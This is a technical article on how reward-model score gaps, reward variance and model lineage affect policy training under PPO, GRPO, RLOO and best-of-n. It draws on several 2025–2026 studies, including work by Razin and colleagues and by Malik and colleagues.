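The gaps also affect how training proceeds under policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer and no KL penalty, the first small update under A raises the best answer's probability about 1.3 times as much as the middle answer's. Under B the ratio is the same, but every change is a tenth as large. Under C the middle answer's probability rises 1.8 times as much as the best answer's, because the two get almost the same reward and the policy produces the middle one more often.

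### What GRPO's division repairs

As in the stale-bread example, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels differences in scale but not in spacing. In a group with one best answer, one middle answer and two worst answers, A and B both produce values of +1.51, +0.30 and −0.90.

For the same group, C produces +1.05, +0.95 and −1.00, so the middle answer still gets almost as much reinforcement as the best one. The spacing between scores matters except in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, the division keeps only the sign of the score difference, so GRPO uses the same information as best-of-n.

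Dividing the scores by their standard deviation also leaves a problem with the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. It has the same effect as keeping the original scores and multiplying the penalty coefficient by the standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.1 on a prompt where the scores have a standard deviation of 2, and like 0.001 where the standard deviation is 0.02. The policy may therefore move as far for a trivial difference in score as for a large one.

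If all the scores in a GRPO group are equal, the reward has no effect on the update and only the KL penalty is left. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 math problems for which 512 attempts by a small Qwen model had all received the same reward. The KL penalty dominated the updates on those problems.

GRPO can also amplify noise when scores barely differ. Suppose eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the highest-scoring answer gets about +1.5, the same as the top answer would typically get on a prompt where real differences in quality have a standard deviation of 2. This doesn't hurt best-of-n, because all eight answers are equally good, but GRPO gives the errors as much weight as real differences.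 Random errors tend to average out over many updates, but a slight, consistent preference for longer answers would not. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make the gradients unstable. Dr. GRPO, a variant, avoids this by leaving out the division.

Even with the division, prompts do not all count equally. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked this out for rewards that are simply right or wrong. If k of G answers are correct, the standard deviation is

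$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

and the strength of the GRPO update is proportional to σ. Without the division it is proportional to σ². In a group of eight, σ is 0.50 if four answers are correct, 0.33 if one is correct, and zero if none are. A prompt with one correct answer therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% without the division.

Bay and Yearick also estimate that on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems with measured success rates, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong and so contribute nothing to training. An ordinary reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so GRPO would nearly always produce an update, whether or not the differences in score reflected differences in quality.

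### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how the size of the gaps affects the speed of training. They measure it by the reward variance, which for a policy π and a prompt x is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. In the three-answer example, it is 0.61 for A and 0.0061 for B.

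Only answers the policy is likely to write contribute much to reward variance. A reward model may score brilliant answers far above terrible ones and still have low reward variance for a policy that writes neither. The same reward model can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

To see why low variance slows training, write the gradient of the average reward as

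$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r])\,\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the objective's gradient is at most the standard deviation of the reward times a factor that depends only on the policy. If the reward hardly varies, the gradient is therefore small. Razin and colleagues prove that it also cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

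Their main theorem concerns the time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance over the training prompts}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, and for ordinary language models that write one token at a time. But it is only a lower bound on the time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound on the expected improvement per update that grows in proportion to the reward variance, and extends the analysis to GRPO.

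A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly if its scores all fall in a tiny range. Razin and colleagues prove that, whatever the starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward models raise the gold reward arbitrarily slowly. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer.

They also prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair of answers wrongly and still train the policy much faster. This reward model gives one good answer a score of 1 and every other answer a score near zero, with the worse answers scoring higher. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly.

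Best-of-n would rank these two reward models in the opposite order. Suppose the policy writes the good answer, which is the best of all answers, 1% of the time. Best-of-16 with the inaccurate reward model returns that answer in 15% of cases and otherwise returns the worst of the 16 samples. With the perfectly accurate reward model, it always returns the best sample.

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-n with any policy and any n, because it selects the sample with the highest gold reward. All perfectly accurate reward models therefore get the same top result on a best-of-n test, including those that would take impractically long to train a policy.

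A more general version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracies, so at nearly every level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. This doesn't imply that accurate reward models generally train policies badly.

### Testing the theory on Pythia

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that they first fine-tuned on example answers. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward. They trained the policy with RLOO, a simpler policy gradient method than PPO. RLOO takes each answer's score and subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so the size of the update depended directly on the gap between the two scores.

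They trained five reward models on preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. The pairs were on-policy (written by the starting policy) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, depending on the reward model. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, with answers written by other models.

They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This doesn't change how the answers to each prompt rank, but it nearly eliminates the differences between their scores on those prompts.

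To compare the reward models fairly, they rescaled each model's scores to a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The reward variance is then roughly the share of the total variation between answers to the *same* prompt. The rest is variation between prompts, for example because all the answers to an easy question score highly. RLOO's baseline largely cancels the variation between prompts, so the policy learns little from it about which answer is better.

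| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one epoch of training, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

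Training directly on ArmoRM was also slower at first than training on one of the five reward models that learned from its labels. ArmoRM was the gold standard, so its scores contained no errors, but its reward variance was lower than that of any of the five.

These correlations come from only six reward models. With the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.98 for variance, and from −0.93 to 0.52 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The five trained reward models fall in the same order whether ranked by variance or by accuracy on the policy's own answers, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. A best-of-n test on the policy's answers might well have ranked those five correctly. The evidence that variance matters apart from accuracy comes mainly from the artificial reward model and ArmoRM.

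GRPO should also largely fix the problem with the artificial reward model. Multiplying all the scores on a prompt by 0.001 has no effect once GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the artificial model should produce almost the same updates as ArmoRM. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, which would weaken the fix if the gaps between scores were tiny. Razin and colleagues did not test this, because they ran GRPO only in a separate experiment with public reward models.

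### How well the result held up

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy in several versions. The table shows correlations after one epoch.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | UltraFeedback accuracy and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
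| Pythia-1B, scores rescaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward model | 0.89 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicted the gain in proxy reward well in nearly every version, but its correlation with the gain in gold reward fell to between 0.26 and 0.41. Part of the correlation with proxy reward also follows from how the gain is measured, because if two policies shift equally far toward their top-ranked answers, the one whose reward model has wider gaps between scores will show the larger gain.

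Variance and accuracy together predicted the gold reward much better than variance alone, except in the last version. Razin and colleagues suggest that variance was less informative there because the reward models were too similar. The five trained reward models all had variances between 0.69 and 0.76.

High reward variance doesn't help if the reward model ranks answers poorly. In the experiment with public reward models, Razin and colleagues trained six starting policies with each of four reward models using RLOO. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it had the lowest accuracy on the policies' own answers. In gold reward, it came last for four of the policies and third for the other two. A best-of-n test would probably have revealed this weakness, because it uses the reward model to rank the policy's own answers.

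### Speed, training budget and long runs

The theorems concern how *fast* the reward rises, so variance matters most when training is short. The correlations come from very early in training. With two answers per prompt, the software counted an epoch as complete after half of the prompts (about 4,100), and the full experiment lasted six such epochs.

In longer runs, accuracy becomes more important. Razin and colleagues found that the gold reward leveled off sooner with the learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and could eventually fall because of overoptimization. Training with more accurate reward models also typically took less KL divergence from the starting policy to reach a given gold reward. A developer who limits KL divergence may therefore prefer a different reward model than a developer who limits training steps.

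Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it also amplifies the noise in a gradient estimated from a few samples, so it is not an easy way to speed up training. Razin and colleagues say that such scaling did not change the trends in preliminary experiments. They used Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each update to the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of a uniform change in scale. The harder problem is a reward model whose score gaps are much narrower on some prompts than on others.

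Low variance may help explain some of the disagreements between best-of-n and PPO, such as the slow progress that Coste and colleagues saw with their largest reward models. It is a less obvious explanation for the poor results of the Llama-based reward models in RewardBench 2, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, which gives a policy that learns slowly more opportunity to catch up.

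The theory also simplifies training. The proofs use exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a handful of answers. The theorem comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models treats each answer separately, so reinforcing one answer has no effect on similar ones. In a real language model, similar answers share weights, so reinforcing one can affect the others.

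### When a mediocre answer scores nearly as well as the best one

Reward model C, which scored the middle answer at 1.9 and the best at 2, has a higher reward variance than A (0.94 versus 0.61), yet training with C favors the middle answer. High initial variance is therefore not enough to train a model well, even when the reward model ranks the answers perfectly.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, analyzes this problem. In one of its simulations, the best answer has a gold reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy is initially more likely to produce the mediocre answer than the best one. Training directly on the gold reward first moves nearly all the probability to the mediocre answer. Progress then almost stops, because the policy now produces mostly one answer and so the reward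 variance is very low.

If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer. The mistake speeds up training even though it lowers the initial variance. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer in the starting policy. In best-of-n, the same mistake can only do harm, because when the sample lacks the best answer, the reward model no longer ranks the mediocre answer above the bad ones.

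They found a similar effect when they used GRPO to train a real language model, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters. They added two formatting rules to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and rewarded the model in one of two ways. Partial credit gave 0.5 for each rule the response followed, while all-or-nothing scoring gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

When the model initially followed one rule much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier rule with partial credit but both rules with all-or-nothing scoring. When the two rules were about equally easy at the start, both kinds of scoring tended to work well.

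Best-of-n could not have detected this difference, because under either kind of scoring it returns a fully correct answer whenever the sample contains one. If the gold reward measures whether the answer follows both rules, both kinds of scoring get the same result at every n.

But all-or-nothing scoring was not reliably better. In the main example, it worked in only about half of the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither rule. If fully correct answers are rare, the model may not produce enough of them to learn from. Partial credit also worked in some cases where one rule was much easier than the other.

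Shang and colleagues then used RLOO to train four policies with each of 13 public reward models, with ArmoRM's scores as the gold reward. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward was below 0.4 for every policy and sometimes negative. They report similar results with GRPO.

The reward model InternLM2-1.8B-Reward ranked 82.8% of the stored answer pairs correctly, a higher accuracy than seven of the other twelve reward models had. But training with it lowered the gold reward of a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy by 1.95, while training with each of the other twelve raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. Slow training cannot explain such a large fall. The policy had not written the stored answers, so this case shows the limits of benchmark accuracy, but not how the reward model would have done in a best-of-n test.

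### Changing the gaps on purpose

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to speed up training by changing the scores while keeping their order. Their method, described in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, makes the variance of the scores in each group as large as possible without changing the average or going outside a fixed range. For example, if four equally likely answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, their adjusted scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0.

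They report that this made GRPO training significantly more efficient. A larger scale can't fully explain the gain, because GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would cancel a uniform increase. The adjustment also changes the spacing between scores, and in this example it turns four different scores into nearly right-or-wrong marks. No answer overtakes another, but the top two now tie, so best-of-n could no longer choose between them.

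*GOPO* (2026) discards the gaps between scores. It gives the highest-scoring answer in a group +2, the lowest −2, and the others evenly spaced values in between. Choi, Saha and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of the scores is more reliable than the distances between them. With this method, reward models A, B and C would all produce the same updates.

Choi and colleagues compared the rank-based method with standard GRPO on summarization and chat, using Qwen3 policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and eight answers per prompt. The rank-based method reached higher proxy rewards throughout training, and another language model, used as a judge, preferred its answers at most checkpoints. In the 8-billion-parameter summarization run, it matched GRPO's final proxy reward on held-out prompts by step 100, and the judge preferred its answers to those of the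 final GRPO policy 52% of the time.

This suggests that the gaps between a learned reward model's scores may contain little useful information beyond the order of the scores. But the rank-based method also makes larger updates. With eight answers per prompt, the values it assigns to answers have an average square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, and Choi and colleagues note that it moves the policy away from its starting point faster. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bigger steps. Using ranks also doesn't remove noise, because the top and bottom answers get +2 and −2 even when their scores don't differ meaningfully.

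## Does the reward model need to share the policy's lineage?

A reward model can improve a policy from a different model family, so the two don't need to share a lineage, but sharing one can still matter a lot. When Malik and colleagues kept the training recipe the same but started the reward model from a Llama checkpoint instead of a Tulu one, the trained policy scored about four points lower, even though the best-of-16 score went up.

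The cause of that drop is still unclear. Some of the obvious explanations don't fit the best-of-16 results, and studies with more distant families found much smaller effects.

### What the comparison covered

The Llama-based reward models shared the policy's pretrained base and its tokenizer, the component that splits text into the units a model reads. The starting checkpoints differed only in their later training, which Meta did for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI did for Tulu. The PPO runs excluded reward models with other tokenizers, so they give no direct evidence about unrelated model families.

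Seven of the 17 reward models allow a fairly clean comparison because they had normal labels, the same learning rate (3 × 10⁻⁶) and one pass through the data. Cells with two numbers show two reward models that had the same recipe.

| Preference data | Tulu start: best-of-16 | Tulu start: PPO | Llama start: best-of-16 | Llama start: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
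| Tulu + Skywork | 53.8 | 60.4 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Skywork | 49.2 | 58.5 | not run | not run |

With the Tulu data alone, starting from Llama raised the average best-of-16 score by 1.4 points and lowered the PPO score by 3.5. With both datasets, it raised the best-of-16 score by just over 2 points and lowered the PPO score by just over 5.

Noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Judging by the two repeated recipes, PPO scores vary between repeats with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. On that estimate, the average drop of 4.4 points is more than six times its standard error. Two repeats are very few, but even in a t-test that allows for this, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance is about 2%.

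The reward model did not have to start from the policy's exact checkpoint. Reward models 1 and 3 started from Tulu 8B RL, a later model that descends from the SFT policy. Policies trained with them scored 59.8 and 59.9, about as high as those trained with the SFT-based reward models. These two reward models also had a lower learning rate, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the starting model, but it suggests that a reward model can start from a descendant of the policy but not from a model on a separate branch.

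A bigger limitation is that Malik and colleagues trained only one starting policy, so their results can't show whether Llama-based reward models are a poor match for Tulu or are poor at training any policy. To find out, someone would also have to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both kinds of reward model. If the match is what matters, the Llama-based ones should do better there.

### Unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar answers?

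Models 16 and 17 shared the policy's lineage but were trained only on Skywork data. Malik and colleagues attribute the models' weaker PPO results to unfamiliar prompts, since the PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference data.

The results could equally well depend on whether the reward model was trained on the policy's own answers. The Tulu preference data includes such answers, written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. In the Pythia experiment by Razin and colleagues, removing the policy's answers from the training data made a reward model less accurate on that policy's answers. Dataset size could also contribute, since the Skywork set is less than a third as large as the Tulu set.

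The effect on training was fairly small. Only model 17 has a direct counterpart, and its policy scored 1.4 points below the average for models 4 and 7, a gap that random variation could plausibly produce. Model 16's policy scored lower still, at 57.0, but no reward model trained on Tulu data had the same settings.

Model 17 also scored about four points below its counterparts in best-of-16, where the prompts came from neither preference dataset, so its weakness wasn't limited to the PPO prompts.

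### What could explain the drop?

A common argument for shared initialization is that a reward model without some of the policy's knowledge may fail to distinguish true statements from plausible inventions, and training may then reward the inventions. Meta gave a similar reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from its own chat models.

This doesn't fit the Tulu result well. Both starting checkpoints had the same pretraining, and their reward models scored similarly on the factuality part of the benchmark. With both preference datasets, the best Llama-based model scored 74.3% and the best one from Tulu 8B SFT scored 73.3%. A serious knowledge gap should also have hurt the best-of-16 results.

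In best-of-16, the Llama-based reward models chose better answers from the starting policy than the Tulu-based ones did. This is evidence against another explanation, that the Llama-based models were worse at judging the policy's answers. Their accuracy could have fallen faster than the Tulu-based models' as training changed the policy, but there would have to be a reason for the difference.

If the Llama-based reward models produced smaller gaps between scores, the usual KL penalty would have kept the policies trained on them too close to the reference model.

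The drop remained when Malik and colleagues reran the training with a weaker penalty, equivalent to enlarging the scores by 54%. A modest difference in scale is therefore an unlikely cause. But a much larger difference might need a bigger correction, and the rerun only tested a weaker penalty. If the Llama-based scores had larger gaps, the penalty was already too weak and the rerun would have made the problem worse. Reporting the best checkpoint should limit the harm from a weak penalty, because earlier checkpoints are less affected.

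Developers often start PPO's value model as a copy of the reward model, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* did in 2020. Malik and colleagues don't say how they started theirs. If they copied the reward model, every run with a Llama-based reward model also had a Llama-based value model.

This could matter because the value model has to predict how the current policy will finish a partly written answer. A network that learned to write in the same way as the policy may do this better, and poor predictions make PPO's updates noisier. Neither best-of-n nor GRPO uses a value model, so best-of-n would not reveal the problem and GRPO would avoid it. A simple test would be to repeat the PPO runs with the same Tulu-based value model every time. If the drop disappeared, the reward models themselves did not cause it.

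### Reward models prefer their own family's style

Another possible explanation is that a reward model favors text that resembles the output of the model it came from. Researchers had already found this tendency in language models acting as judges. Malik and colleagues looked for it in reward models, using 977 prompts with answers from eight language models.

Scores from different reward models aren't on a common scale, so the researchers converted them to ranks. For each prompt, every reward model ranked the eight answers, and the researchers averaged each language model's ranks. They then compared reward models by starting checkpoint. The eight language models don't need to be equally good for this comparison to work. If Tulu's answers are poor, all the reward models should rank them low, but Tulu-based ones may still rank them higher than the others do.

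Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen showed a slight but statistically significant preference for answers from their own model family. This preference remained when the reward models were separated by training data. Training on the Tulu preference data also increased the preference for Tulu's answers.

A best-of-n test hides most of this bias. Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's quality q and a bonus b for sounding like a particular family:

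$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + b$$

If all 16 answers come from the same policy and get the same bonus, the differences between their scores don't change, so the same answer wins. The bonus also cancels at the start of reinforcement learning, because subtracting the value model's estimate or the group average removes it.

The bonus stops cancelling out when answers differ in how much they resemble the favored style. Suppose the bonus is 1 point for a complete change from Tulu's style to Llama's. If the starting policy's answers differ by only a tenth of that range, their bonuses differ by at most 0.1 points, which will rarely change which of 16 answers scores highest. But PPO can repeat a small change over many updates, and a policy that moved fully to Llama's style would gain a full point of reward without giving better answers. A Tulu-based reward model would reward the policy for staying close to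 its original style, much as a KL penalty does.

This would explain why best-of-16 and PPO disagreed, but the measurement on 977 prompts doesn't test it, because it compared answers from different language models rather than from one policy at different stages of training. It's also unclear why Llama's style should lower the scores. Malik and colleagues considered using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate the answers for best-of-16 but rejected it because it already did too well on the tasks, so one might expect moving toward such a model to help.

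### A reward model can suit one policy and not another

Razin and colleagues prove that the best reward model can depend on the starting policy, even when lineage is not a factor. In their example, a prompt has two good answers. Reward model P scores the first answer 1 and every other answer −1. Reward model Q does the same for the second answer.

A policy that already writes the first answer fairly often will learn quickly from P. If that policy almost never writes the second answer, Q gives nearly all its outputs the same score, so the policy has little to learn from. A policy that writes the second answer fairly often but almost never writes the first will learn better from Q. All the policies in the proof start with the same average gold reward, so initial quality doesn't explain the difference.

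The difference in speed can be arbitrarily large. For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, making the favored answer 100 times rarer raises the proven minimum training time about tenfold.

A best-of-n test on the same policy would detect this mismatch. If the policy writes the first answer 10% of the time and the second once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 returns the first in 81% of cases with P and the second in 0.16% of cases with Q. The theorem therefore can't explain the Tulu result, where the same policy wrote the best-of-16 answers and the test still favored the wrong reward models. The theorem does show that a test on another policy's answers could reverse the ranking.

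### Does a family tie help?

The theorem doesn't settle whether related models tend to work well together in practice. Razin and colleagues' runs with six policies and four public reward models offer some evidence. Four of the policies had Llama ancestry, as did two of the reward models, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and Ivison and colleagues' RM-Tulu-V2-8B. The other two policies were Pythia models, and none of the reward models was related to them. The table shows the average gain in gold reward over three RLOO runs.

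| Policy | Gemma-based GRM | Llama-based GRM | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

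A reward model with Llama ancestry ranked first for every Llama policy, but one of these reward models also ranked first for Pythia-2.8B. The Llama-based reward models were also larger than the Gemma-based ones, so they may have ranked first for reasons other than shared lineage.

A fairer test compares the two GRM reward models, which share a training method, to see whether the Llama-based one has a bigger advantage on Llama policies. On average, it gained 0.011 more than the Gemma-based one on those policies, while the two gained almost exactly the same amount on the Pythia policies. The 0.011 difference is small, since individual results for these two reward models varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.011.

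The GRPO results are no clearer. On Pythia-1B, the Gemma-based GRM gained 0.131 and the Llama-based one gained 0.067. On the two Llama policies, their gains differed by at most 0.009. Sharing the Llama lineage with the policy may have helped the Llama-based reward model narrow the gap, but one Pythia policy is too little evidence to establish this.

Shared lineage also seems to have had a small effect on accuracy. On the policies' own answers, the Llama-based GRM was 2.1 to 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the Gemma-based one for Llama policies, and 0 to 1.5 points more accurate for Pythia policies. A best-of-n test can detect a ranking advantage like this. The Tulu result was different because the related reward models did worse in best-of-16 but better in PPO.

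In the experiment by Ivison and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter reward models had the same kind of later training as the 13-billion-parameter policy but could not share its pretrained weights, because they were a different size. Policies trained with them were still slightly better than those trained with 13B reward models that used the same preference data. So the reward model did not need to share the policy's pretrained weights in this experiment, and sharing them was not sufficient for the Llama-based reward models in the Tulu 3 experiment.

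### Crossing model families with PPO

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, provide the broadest test across families. They used PPO to train four policies with each of several reward models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks and multiple random seeds. The table shows how many points each policy gained over its starting version with each of the five ordinary reward models, calculated from the paper's averages.

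| Reward model | Starting checkpoint | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM2 7B | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM2 20B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | Gemma 2 27B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| WorldPM-72B | 72B model from the Qwen group | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |

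All four policies were instruction-tuned. The Llama policy was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the checkpoint from which Skywork-Reward-8B was built, yet that reward model improved the policy slightly less than the Gemma-based one trained on the same data did. Skywork-Reward-8B also improved both Qwen policies about as much as it improved the Llama policy. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are therefore not generally bad for training policies, and PPO can succeed when the reward model and policy come from different families.

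WorldPM-72B came first and Skywork-Reward-27B second for every policy. If lineage mattered more than the overall quality of the reward model, the order should have changed more from one policy to the next.

The lower-ranked reward models show some sign of a family advantage. On the two Qwen policies, which were unrelated to either pair, the two InternLM reward models produced average gains 1.9 and 1.6 points smaller than the two Skywork models did. On the InternLM policy, the difference was only 0.2 points. The family tie may have added about 1.5 points to the InternLM reward models' gains, even though the policy came from a later generation.

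The same calculation gives a smaller figure for Llama. Skywork-Reward-8B trailed Skywork-Reward-27B by 0.2 points on the Llama policy and by an average of 0.6 points on the other three. WorldPM-72B showed no consistent advantage on Qwen policies. These comparisons are rough because the reward models also differ in size and, except for the Skywork pair, in training data. But they suggest that shared lineage gives an advantage of between zero and 1.5 points, well below the 4.4 points in the Tulu comparison.

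Something more specific than distance between model families may have caused the larger drop. If distance alone were the cause, a Llama-based reward model should have harmed a Qwen policy more than a Tulu policy built on the same pretrained base as the reward model. But Dou and colleagues found that it helped the Qwen policies. The two studies used different training software, data and evaluations, so they don't identify the cause. Together, though, they make it hard to defend a general rule against mixing families.

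### Learning from many policies' answers

Dou and colleagues designed reward models, called POLAR, to recognize differences between policies. They first trained each reward model on text from 184 language models and checkpoints. Each training example has three continuations of the same text, two from one model and one from another, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the pair from the same model. They then fine-tuned it on about 150,000 examples ranked by people.

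In reinforcement learning, a POLAR model scores each of the policy's answers by comparing it with a reference answer from a stronger language model. The score therefore measures how closely the policy behaves like a chosen target, which can come from any model family.

The 7-billion-parameter version improved all four policies by 6.0 to 9.0 points. It started from an InternLM2.5 model, but the Llama policy gained the most. In a separate experiment, the InternLM policy gained 3.2 points with an ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings. Adding reference answers raised the gain to 4.3 points, and adding the pretraining raised it to 6.7, so the pretraining contributed more than the reference answers.

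Comparing answers with a reference can introduce its own style preference. In one example, the prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference simply gives the correct number. A reworded correct answer scored −1.3, one that spelled out the word before giving the number scored −6.5, and one that simply gave the wrong number scored about −9.5. The difference between the two correct answers was larger than the difference between the longer correct answer and the wrong one.

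Best-of-n would still choose a correct answer in this example, but in PPO those gaps would also push the policy strongly toward short answers. Whether that push is useful depends on the target. The developer can control the target more easily when they choose the reference than when the preference comes from the reward model's lineage.

The POLAR results are another reason to be cautious about tests on fixed answers. The 1.8- and 7-billion-parameter versions predicted human preferences about equally well, but the Llama policy scored 3.6 points higher when trained with the larger one. Lineage probably doesn't explain this difference, since both versions started from the same model series.

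### Reward models that adapt during training

Another approach is to let the reward model change along with the policy. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, gave the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The method, R2M, works like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the software saves its hidden states.
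2. A small added network combines those hidden states with the reward model's own reading of each answer. Their influence grows as training continues.
3. The reward model scores the answers, and the reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt become a new preference pair. Training on these pairs updates the added network and the final scoring layer, but not the rest of the reward model.

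The method is cheap because the new pairs need no human labels. But the reward model learns from its own rankings, so a consistent mistake could become stronger. Answers to the same prompt also often get nearly equal scores late in training, so the method adds a term that widens the gaps between those scores.

A Qwen policy and a Llama policy were trained with GRPO using the same reward model, which was based on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length.

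| | Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.9% |
| GRPO, fixed reward model | 22.7% | 29.5% |
| GRPO, only the scoring layer adapts | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| GRPO, R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% |

Even without adaptation, the Llama-based reward model improved the unrelated Qwen policy by 7.2 points and the related Llama policy by 6.6. The policies differ in size and starting level, so the gains aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that using a different model family hurt. This experiment used GRPO, which has no value model, so the result is consistent with the value model causing the drop in the Tulu experiment. But PPO, which does have a value model, also worked across families in Dou and colleagues' experiments, which limits that explanation.

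R2M added 6.1 points for the Llama policy and 3.1 for the Qwen policy. If it worked mainly by compensating for the difference between model families, the Qwen policy should have gained more. It may instead work mainly by helping the reward model keep up with changes in the policy, which happen whatever the lineage.

The hidden states seemed to contribute useful information. With RLOO on the Llama policy, R2M reached a win rate of 34.5%, compared with 28.4% for the fixed reward model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered R2M's win rate to 25.4%. Removing the term that widens score gaps lowered it only to 32.3%, so that term accounts for about a third of the improvement.

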